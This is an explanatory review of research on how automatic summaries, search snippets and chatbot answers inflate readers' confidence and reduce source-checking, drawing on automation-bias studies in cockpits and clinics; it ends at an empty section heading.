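# How automatic summaries, definitions and answers can make readers overconfident and less likely to check the source

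## What the illusion is and how it can be measured

An automatic summary is any definition, summary or answer that software extracts or writes from source texts and shows above them or in their place. Search engines show one above the list of links, and reading tools open one beside a difficult term. Chatbots produce one for almost any question, using large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Psychologists, philosophers and software designers have studied how automatic summaries affect readers. Much of this work concerns the illusion of understanding, which means believing that one understands something better than a test shows. The rest concerns how much readers trust the summary and whether they go back to the source.

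Suppose a homeowner asks a search engine whether a heat pump still heats a house in freezing weather. She reads in a two-sentence summary above the links that heat pumps draw heat from outdoor air even below freezing, and that modern ones do so efficiently. She feels the matter is settled and closes the page. Four different things may have happened.

- She feels she understands more than she does. Asked whether she knows how a heat pump works, she would now say yes, though she could not explain how a machine gets heat out of cold air.
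- She trusts the text more than its accuracy warrants. She would put the chance that it is right at 98%, when summaries of this kind are right 90% of the time.
- She checks the source less. Without the summary she would have opened an installer's guide.
- She ends with a false or thinner belief. The guide explains that output drops as the air gets colder and that some houses need a backup heater, and she never learns this.

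A study can support one of these claims without settling the others. A log of clicks can show that people open fewer sources, but not what they believe. A quiz can detect a false belief without showing whether the reader was confident in it. A reader can overestimate how well she understands a summary even when the summary is accurate. She can also skip the source and still be right, as most people will be if most summaries are right.

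The kinds of error the text can contain depend on how the software made it. An extractive summary copies passages from the source, but the software may leave out a condition that limited a copied sentence, or pick a passage that answers a slightly different question. A generative summary is new text from a language model, which can make the same mistakes and can also assert something that no source contains. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports that language models tend to overgeneralise from their source material. It also describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because such summaries often omit critical details.

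### Why a short answer can feel like understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, a form of overconfidence in which people overrate how well they could explain how something works. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation with a causal connection between each step and the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the original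 studies.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. One explanation is that people swap a hard question for an easier one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a question about the physics of a Bluetooth speaker or about how to pair it with a phone. The homeowner knows what a heat pump does and may mistake this for knowing how it works. People may also mistake having access to knowledge for having the knowledge themselves, a possibility that matters for studies in which people rate their own knowledge more highly after searching the web.

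The basic finding is solid. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people explain one device and then re-rate all six on their list. Ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. For example, people thought they knew less about zippers after trying to explain how a helicopter flies. In a second experiment, with 327 participants, a control group explained nothing and instead retyped a paragraph describing a room. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as in the group that wrote explanations. Some of the classic effect may therefore come from being asked the same thing twice, and some from a general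 loss of confidence that has little to do with the device being rated. An experiment on summaries that uses the rate-explain-rate method needs a control group that explains nothing, and ideally it would also grade the explanations.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to apply the term "illusion". Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, hold that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do, and that a satisfying explanation can remove the motive to look deeper. One illusion they list is the recipient's belief that whoever gave an explanation understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether incomplete understanding is enough to count as an illusion. All scientific explanations are incomplete, and someone who treats them as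 provisional knows this. The same seems true for readers of summaries. A homeowner who thinks "that's the gist, and I couldn't tell you more" is not under an illusion, even though their understanding is thin.

Two smooth sentences can produce this feeling partly because of processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read or an answer feels to obtain. People tend to take this ease as a sign of truth or knowledge. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements either in black on white or in yellow on white, which is hard to read. Readers judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but stayed at chance for the yellow ones. Ease can also let errors through. People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark are more likely to notice that it was Noah if the font is hard to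 read, according to *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*. But the same article describes a study in which an infographic, easier to take in than a news story, left people better at spotting false health news. An easy text can free effort for thinking, though readers may not use it that way.

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention and can finish almost none of their inquiries, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. They treat confusion as a signal to continue and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop. Relying on that feeling is reasonable, because making sure they fully understood something would require the exhaustive investigation they are trying to avoid. But because they skip that investigation, they can feel clear about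 something they don't understand. Anything that makes a reader feel clear before she meets the flaws will end her inquiry too soon.

Nguyen's own cases are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics, and much of the argument concerns people who fake clarity on purpose. Applying it to automatic summaries is a fairly natural extension, since Nguyen allows that an environment can exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes nearly the same mechanism for AI. Instant, fluent answers reduce the difficulty signals that normally prompt people to monitor their thinking, which encourages them to accept answers rather than verify them. Nguyen presents the stopping signal as a plausible hypothesis that still needs empirical work, so it is best treated as a reason to expect less checking and to look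 for the effect in data.

Nguyen, however, cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth wherever a person meets more true statements than false ones, and a better guide the higher the share of true ones. If nine summaries in ten are right, a reader who believes whatever reads easily will be right nine times in ten. But a language model can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one, and when it does, ease of reading won't help her tell which is wrong.

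### Putting a number on overconfidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and performance. Someone who believes she got 75% of the answers right, and did get 75% right, is well calibrated, to use the example in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*. The bias score measures departures from this:

bias = confidence − performance, both on the same scale.

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. People can be overconfident even without automatic summaries. In *Unskilled and unaware*, students estimated their exam score at 78.5 on average but scored 67.8, a bias of 10.7 points. A study therefore needs a comparison group that did not see an automatic summary before it can attribute overconfidence to one.

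In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. They scored about 13, three points better than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study of 452 people, which had its own group without AI, found the same pattern even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*).

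It isn't immediately clear which of the four claims this supports, because participants estimated the score they and ChatGPT had achieved together. Someone who assumed that ChatGPT was nearly always right would overestimate that score without feeling any cleverer, which would be excess trust in the machine. For this sort of reason, Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* for separating four quantities: the output people produce, their underlying understanding, the accuracy of their confidence, and their view of their own ability. Bastani and colleagues found that these moved in different directions among mathematics students. Fernandes and colleagues report that the students did 48% better on practice problems with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in the exam. The students did not recognise the decline, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026).

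The definition requires both measures to be on the same scale, which excludes much of the published evidence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, most of them students, learned a concept with one of four chatbots. Those with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on a five-point scale, and a researcher graded their explanations at 1.90 out of 3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these figures become 0.91 and 0.63, an apparent bias of 0.28. The same conversion gives 0.04 for a version that prompted people to explain the material to themselves. But the conversion assumes that a rating of 5 meant "I would get full marks", and the rating question was not tied to the marking scheme. The grades on this task also did not differ significantly between the four groups. The study offers suggestive evidence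 about how well people felt they understood the concept, but it does not provide a true bias score.

Trust in the text is easier to measure on a common scale, because people can state it as a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers better. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and accuracy on the chosen sets was only 50 to 63%. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high on those sets for that reason alone.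 The effect of length does not depend on this choice of questions, and it is what one would expect if readers judge a text by the impression it gives.

A reader with a bias score of zero can still accept wrong summaries. Suppose she sees 100 summaries, 90 of them right, and accepts every one with 90% confidence. Her calibration is perfect, but she has accepted all ten errors. Researchers call accepting wrong machine outputs overreliance, and rejecting correct ones underreliance. A warier reader who rejects 20 of the 100, including five of the errors, halves her overreliance but also rejects 15 correct summaries. Any remedy that makes people more suspicious of all outputs will have both effects, so a study that counts only the errors caught will overstate its benefit. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is counted as overreliance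 when the output is wrong.

Confidence and overreliance can rise together. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT became more confident and also accepted a substantial amount of incorrect advice. Fluency may have been the cause, but the experiment did not vary it, so it could not test this. Few studies measure such effects, given how much people worry about AI and learning. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviewed 56 studies from after ChatGPT's release. Only one had measured calibration or overconfidence, and it used a diagnostic feedback system without generative AI.

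### When it pays to check

It is tempting to treat every unopened source as a lapse. Checking takes time, though, and a reader who opened every source would get little use out of summaries. Let *p* be the chance that the summary contains an error, *d* the chance that checking finds the error, *L* the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost of checking. Then checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

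Suppose that one in ten of the summaries the homeowner reads is wrong, and that she would find the error four times in five if she read the installer's guide, which takes three minutes. An error she missed would lead to 100 minutes of phone calls and rearranged appointments. Checking would therefore save her 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 minutes on average, more than the three minutes it takes, so she should open the guide. But she believes that only 2% of summaries are wrong, in which case checking would save only 0.02 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 minutes, so she doesn't open it.

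Given what she believes, the homeowner is right to skip the guide. The break-even error rate here is 3.75%, and anyone who thinks the rate is lower will skip the guide without being lazy or careless. With smaller stakes, even a perfectly informed reader should skip it. If a missed error wasted only 30 minutes, checking would take three minutes and save an average of 2.4. Skipping the source is therefore often reasonable, and a low click rate is weak evidence that readers are at fault. The homeowner's mistake is overestimating how reliable the summary is, which loses her an average of five minutes each time she faces such a choice.

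The other quantities vary too. A reader can find an extracted sentence in seconds by searching the page, but a generated sentence may condense several paragraphs, which makes checking slower and errors easier to miss. The formula also counts only errors, so it leaves out the value of opening the guide to understand heat pumps. The guide would have taught the homeowner about backup heaters even if the whole summary was true.

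Experience would correct her estimate only slowly. With a true error rate of 10% and a four-in-five chance of catching an error, each check has an 8% chance of finding one. Ten checks in a row would find nothing 43% of the time, which would reassure her. If she does not check, she will discover an error only if it has consequences she can see. Nguyen notes that a bad theory of bridge-building is exposed when the bridges fall down, while many other subjects offer no such test. A house that stays cold in January is a test of that kind, but a summary about a medieval treaty or the causes of inflation may never be tested this way, so she can go on believing her estimate of 2% for years.

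## Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The students with the computer missed events that the others almost never missed, and they often followed its advice when accurate gauges contradicted it. The gauges were on the same screen as the advice, whereas the homeowner has to leave the results page to check her summary.

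### The flight-simulator experiment

The 80 undergraduates each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four other studies, describes their tasks. Throughout each flight, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft. Meanwhile the aircraft moved across a map, and whenever it passed a red or blue triangle they pressed the button of that colour. They also watched a set of gauges. If a needle entered a red zone they pressed that gauge's button, and if three did so at once they pressed a reset button. A gauge they missed went back to normal after ten seconds.

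Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The other half had the same gauges and map but no aid. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, all of these students remembered that the gauges were always accurate.

The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice.

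On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average works out to 59%.) Even a wrong button press counted as a response, so the students seem not to have noticed the events they missed. Commission errors were more common. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

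Both groups faced the same unannounced events on the same gauges, so the aid explains the difference in omission errors, not hard-to-see events or boredom with watching dials. Commission errors can't be compared this way because the other group received no wrong instructions, but the students who did had everything they needed to reject them. The counts don't show whether students who followed a wrong instruction never looked at the gauge, or looked and trusted the aid instead.

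On average, the students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A survey that asks readers how reliable they think automatic summaries are could miss overreliance in the same way.

Aviation Today (2000) saw the gap between the groups as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, scoring 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for the students without it. They responded correctly to 94% of the 88 events on which the aid worked, against 82% for the other group, and this more than made up for their errors on the other twelve events.

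### Why people follow the machine

One explanation for automation bias that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discuss in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), is that people save effort, since following a prompt is less work than comparing it with a gauge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The simulator results give this explanation only mixed support. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as students without it did, and reported trying as hard. However, the questions were about tracking and responding quickly, and someone can try hard at both without checking anything.

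Another explanation is that people may defer to the computer, treating it as a better judge than themselves or as a colleague whose job is to watch the gauges. In Skitka's data, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered that question after the flights, when a student who had followed the aid throughout might well describe it that way. The students' low estimates of the aid's reliability also count against the idea that they were overly impressed by it.

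Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role. In the experiments they reviewed, people failed to notice a machine's failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and did much better when monitoring was their only task. On this account, the students' attention moved from the gauges to the joystick. It can also explain why someone might follow wrong advice after looking at a gauge, since people can look at a reading without taking it in. But it doesn't easily explain why Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, which should have improved if the aid had freed attention for the joystick.

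A missed event does not prove that a student was careless, because even an ideal monitor would not watch a reliable machine constantly, just as it is not always worth checking a summary. Here, though, the students without the aid caught nearly all of the six events and tracked about as well as those with it. The students with the aid could apparently have used the prompts and kept watching the gauges without tracking much worse.

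Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training may still reduce it. In Skitka's second study, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. But students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed on average 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The same training did not reduce omission errors, possibly because seeing an instruction can remind people to check it, while nothing reminds them to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

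*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also gave only partial protection. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

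The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate in about 7% of assessments, both with and without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under time pressure. The study had too few cases to go beyond descriptive statistics.

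### Clinicians with wrong advice from a language model

Automation bias is plausibly worse with a language model that gives reasons in fluent prose than with a gauge that shows a number, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Several experiments have now examined how clinicians respond when a model's advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About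 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those.

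Both groups had AI, so the 14-point gap does not measure how much using AI lowered scores. Correct recommendations probably raised the control group's scores, so part of the gap may be help that the other group did not get. A group with no AI would have made it possible to separate this from harm. Other work suggests that at least some kinds of AI do cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without them.

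A doctor can also agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it, because a hard case can mislead both the doctor and the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The doctors saw its suggestions in only some of the consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. At most 17 of the 56 percentage points therefore appear to be an effect of the advice, and with so few doctors the difference was not statistically significant. A study that counts all agreement with wrong advice as automation bias, without such a baseline, will overstate the bias.

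In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with the model's mistakes left in place. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the model's first choice 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the other two formats. Some of that agreement would have happened without AI, but the difference between formats is large. Step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, perhaps because radiologists could find the step that had gone wrong.

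Orson Xu led a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and the physicians' accuracy held steady. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

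The physicians in Pakistan seemed less resilient, at least compared with a group that received perfect advice. Timing may also matter. Xu's team found that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. People who read an automatic summary on an unfamiliar subject nearly always see the answer first.

Clinicians sometimes defer to automated advice less than they should. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in working clinics. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that a language model produced after raising a red alert about a clinician's notes, and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the panel considered most of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. An experiment that contains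 only wrong advice cannot detect this underreliance.

### How a good average hides overreliance

Suppose an AI tool produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right. A reader accepts 88 of the right outputs and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. She makes 91 correct decisions, accepting 88 right outputs and rejecting 3 wrong ones, which is slightly better than the tool's own accuracy. But her overreliance, the share of wrong outputs she accepted, is 70%. She could miss nearly all of the tool's errors and still have high overall accuracy, because only a tenth of the outputs are wrong.

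Now compare her with someone who accepts everything and with a warier reader.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader in the example | 88 | 7 | 91 | 70% |
| Reader who accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| Warier reader | 82 | 2 | 90 | 20% |

The three readers are almost equally accurate, but an accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, whatever their consequences in practice. Suppose that accepting a wrong output adds ten hours of later work and rejecting a right one adds an hour. The first reader then loses 72 hours, the second 100 and the third 28. If both mistakes added the same amount of work, the first reader would do best and her overreliance would hardly matter.

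The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is to notice that readers aren't checking it. If 99 of 100 outputs are right, a reader who never questions them makes 99 correct decisions. In Xu's results for laypeople, explanations produced a gain of 13 when the AI was right and a loss of 21 when it was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. At 90%, the average gain would be nearly ten points, but people would still do much worse on the one case in ten where the AI was wrong.

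Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found the same pattern among 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician got worse. In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). When they were wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. Answering alone first may also have protected the physicians from false reliance, if Xu's finding about timing applies here.

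Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, but that total includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The experts switched to the AI's side of the diagnostic threshold only 67 times, so more than half of those switches were from a correct judgement to a wrong one.

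### From gauges to sources

Students in the simulator could check the aid with a glance, but a reader has to open the source, find the passage and read it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so we would expect readers of automatic summaries to check even less than the students did. However, readers don't have to steer with a joystick while they check, and the source will still be available if they take longer.

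The students also knew that their gauges were always right, whereas a web page can be out of date or mistaken, so a reader who believes a summary over its source is not always making an error. A reader who never opens the source has not overridden any evidence, because she hasn't seen it. Clinicians are somewhere between the students and this reader. They have the facts of the case in front of them and years of training to test a diagnosis against. But in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking only about 70% of the text that AI drafted for them, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey could not show whether they were skipping the safe parts or had stopped looking.

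Omissions may be the hardest errors for a reader to catch. When the aid in the simulator failed to announce an event, anyone who looked at the gauge could still see the needle in the red zone. But if the homeowner's summary leaves out the backup heater, she can't discover the omission by rereading the summary, because nothing in it looks wrong.

Moving the source closer would make checking easier, but the simulator experiment suggests that this may not be enough. The gauges were on the same screen, and students still followed most of the wrong instructions. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors did something similar. An AI had wrongly sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment for a fictitious disease, and the doctors then saw how the patients fared.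 In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the second, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

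## Web search and featured snippets: mistaking found answers for one's own knowledge

The students in the flight simulator knew all along that the advice came from a computer, but people who look something up online can lose track of where an answer came from and mistake it for their own knowledge. This is a different mistake from trusting a machine too much. The homeowner could distrust everything a search engine shows her and still feel afterwards that she knows a lot about heating.

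Most experiments on this mistake predate Google's AI Overviews. The results pages in those experiments showed links and sometimes a passage copied from a web page.

### Searching for one thing and feeling surer about another

Frank Keil, who described the illusion of explanatory depth with Leonid Rozenblit, later ran nine experiments on web search with Matthew Fisher and Mariel Goddu, published in 2015 as *Searching for explanations*. PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) describes the basic procedure. Participants first rated how well they could explain the answers to common questions, such as how zippers work. Some searched the internet to confirm their explanation before giving the rating, while the others were told not to use it. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions from several unrelated fields, and those who had searched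 gave themselves higher ratings.

People who have just read about zippers do know more about zippers, so a higher rating on that topic could be accurate. But reading about zippers doesn't teach anyone about tornadoes, so on the unrelated topics, searching seems to have raised people's ratings without adding to their knowledge.

In the early experiments, people who searched spent far longer on the first task than people who did not, and they read explanations that the others never saw. Either difference, rather than the searching itself, could have made them feel generally well informed. In a later experiment, the researchers therefore told the searchers which page to find on the *Scientific American* website and showed the other group the text of that page. Both groups now had the same explanation to read, which should also have brought their times closer together, but the searchers still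 rated themselves higher. When participants received a link to the page instead of searching for it, the effect shrank or disappeared, although they too had gone online and read. Extra reading time is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect.

Ratings also rose after searches that turned up no answer. They rose less, or not at all, when the later questions were about people's own lives, which the internet has little information about. Fisher and colleagues concluded that searching itself makes people feel knowledgeable, but only about subjects the internet might help with.

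These results do not establish that the searchers were overconfident, because the experiments did not measure how well anyone could answer the questions, as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. The searchers may have overestimated their knowledge, or the other group may have underestimated theirs. Someone who faces a question about zippers without help may notice how little she knows, and this can make her doubt her knowledge of other topics too, as happened when Meyers and colleagues had people explain how a helicopter flies.

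### Predicting a test without Google

*People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes eight experiments that Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, published in 2021. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions either with Google or on their own. Those with Google got more answers right and were more confident that they could find information, which is reasonable, but they were also more confident in their own memory. In a later experiment, participants predicted their score on a second test without Google, then took it. Those who had used Google on the first test predicted higher scores than the others but did no better.

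Ward's participants knew that they would not be able to look up the answers, which removes one doubt about the earlier work. Someone who says she could explain how tornadoes form may be assuming that she could look it up.

People may make this mistake partly because they treat a good score as their own. Ward told some participants who had worked without Google that they had answered eight out of ten questions correctly, whatever their real score. Those who believed it were about as confident in their memory as the people who had used Google. Using Google for questions of medium difficulty raised people's predictions and their opinion of their intelligence and memory, but using it for easy questions did not change how they judged themselves.

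Ward's explanation emphasises speed. Searching feels like remembering because an answer comes almost as soon as a person thinks of the question. In Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward argues that Google is too fast for people to consider what they do and do not know. When Ward delayed search results by 25 seconds, people were no more confident than those who had worked without Google. Writing down an answer before searching also lowered their confidence.

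In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions using their own knowledge, Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and tried to recall how they had answered each. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to think an answer from the internet had come from their own memory. Ward suggests that the extra text on a Wikipedia page reminds people that the answer came from outside. However, the Wikipedia group also received a direct link to each page, so they did not have to search. In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, a link was enough to weaken the effect.

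A 25-second delay makes a search less fluent, but it also gives people time to try to remember the answer and fail. *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2022) offers some evidence on which matters. In the study, 178 people received 15 trivia questions. One group searched for each answer immediately, another had to think for six seconds before searching, and a third answered every question unaided before searching for any of them. Everyone then predicted their score on a similar quiz without a search engine. The first two groups both predicted about 73%, so six seconds of thought made no difference, but the group that had committed to answers first predicted 62%. Fluency alone doesn't explain this well, and people may stay overconfident until something shows them what they don't know.

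In a second experiment, Flanagin and Lew also tested ready-made answers. First, 266 people answered the questions unaided. Some then searched for the correct answers, some received a list of them and some got nothing. The searchers rated their own memory at 3.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 for people who received the list and 3.36 for people who got nothing. The list did not improve people's view of their memory, and it slightly lowered their opinion of their own thinking. The searchers did not predict significantly higher scores on a future quiz than the other groups, perhaps because everyone had begun by finding out what they didn't know.

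More confidence can be an improvement. In the third experiment, the most capable participants tended to underestimate how they had done compared with others, and access to web answers removed this tendency.

### How featured snippets work and what they do to confidence

A featured snippet is a passage that Google extracts from a web page and shows in a box above the links, so someone who searches with a question may also receive a ready-made answer. Fisher mentions these boxes as a reason people may not need to click at all. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) cites estimates that snippets appear in 13% to 27% of searches. The queries are typically short questions, and the answer is usually a paragraph from a prominent site such as Wikipedia.

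Bink and colleagues made the snippets for their experiment with a language model that searches a page for the passage that answers a given question. People then chose the most useful passages from the candidates it found. The result is an extractive summary, so its words appear on the page, but the page may be wrong. An ordinary search result gives the page's address and title first, with a short description underneath, while a featured snippet puts the answer first, so someone reading from top to bottom sees the answer before learning who wrote it.

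Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, compared people who had immediate access to featured snippets with people who had delayed access or none. Immediate access made people more confident in their own knowledge, both on the topics they had looked up and on unrelated ones. The delayed group could read snippets too, so the information in the snippets does not explain the difference between the two groups. The result agrees with Ward's experiment on slow search and has the same two possible explanations.

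Ordinary search results also carry short previews, and these alone may be enough to raise confidence. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, confirmed that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. In the last of their four experiments, some participants did not search but saw a list of results with previews before reading the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched.

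The act of searching may therefore matter less than Fisher and colleagues thought, because their participants who followed a link missed the results page as well as the search. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that a preview makes the full explanation feel familiar when people read it. Familiarity can't fully explain the effect, though, since it would not make people more confident about topics they had never looked up, and Fisher and colleagues found that even unsuccessful searches raised ratings.

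If a preview has this effect, a summary could make readers overconfident even when they open the source. The homeowner would recognise the summary's points in the installer's guide and might feel she had known them all along.

*Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments in which conversing with a digital agent, unlike using a search engine, did not raise people's opinion of their own minds. A humanlike agent may even have lowered it. People seem to remember that an answer is not their own when something appears to have told it to them. If so, a chatbot would cause less of this confusion than a search engine. The effect of an AI Overview is harder to predict, because a language model writes it but it appears on a results page, where a featured snippet would be.

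The finding concerns people's view of their own abilities, and they could still trust the agent's answers too much.

### Believing a wrong snippet

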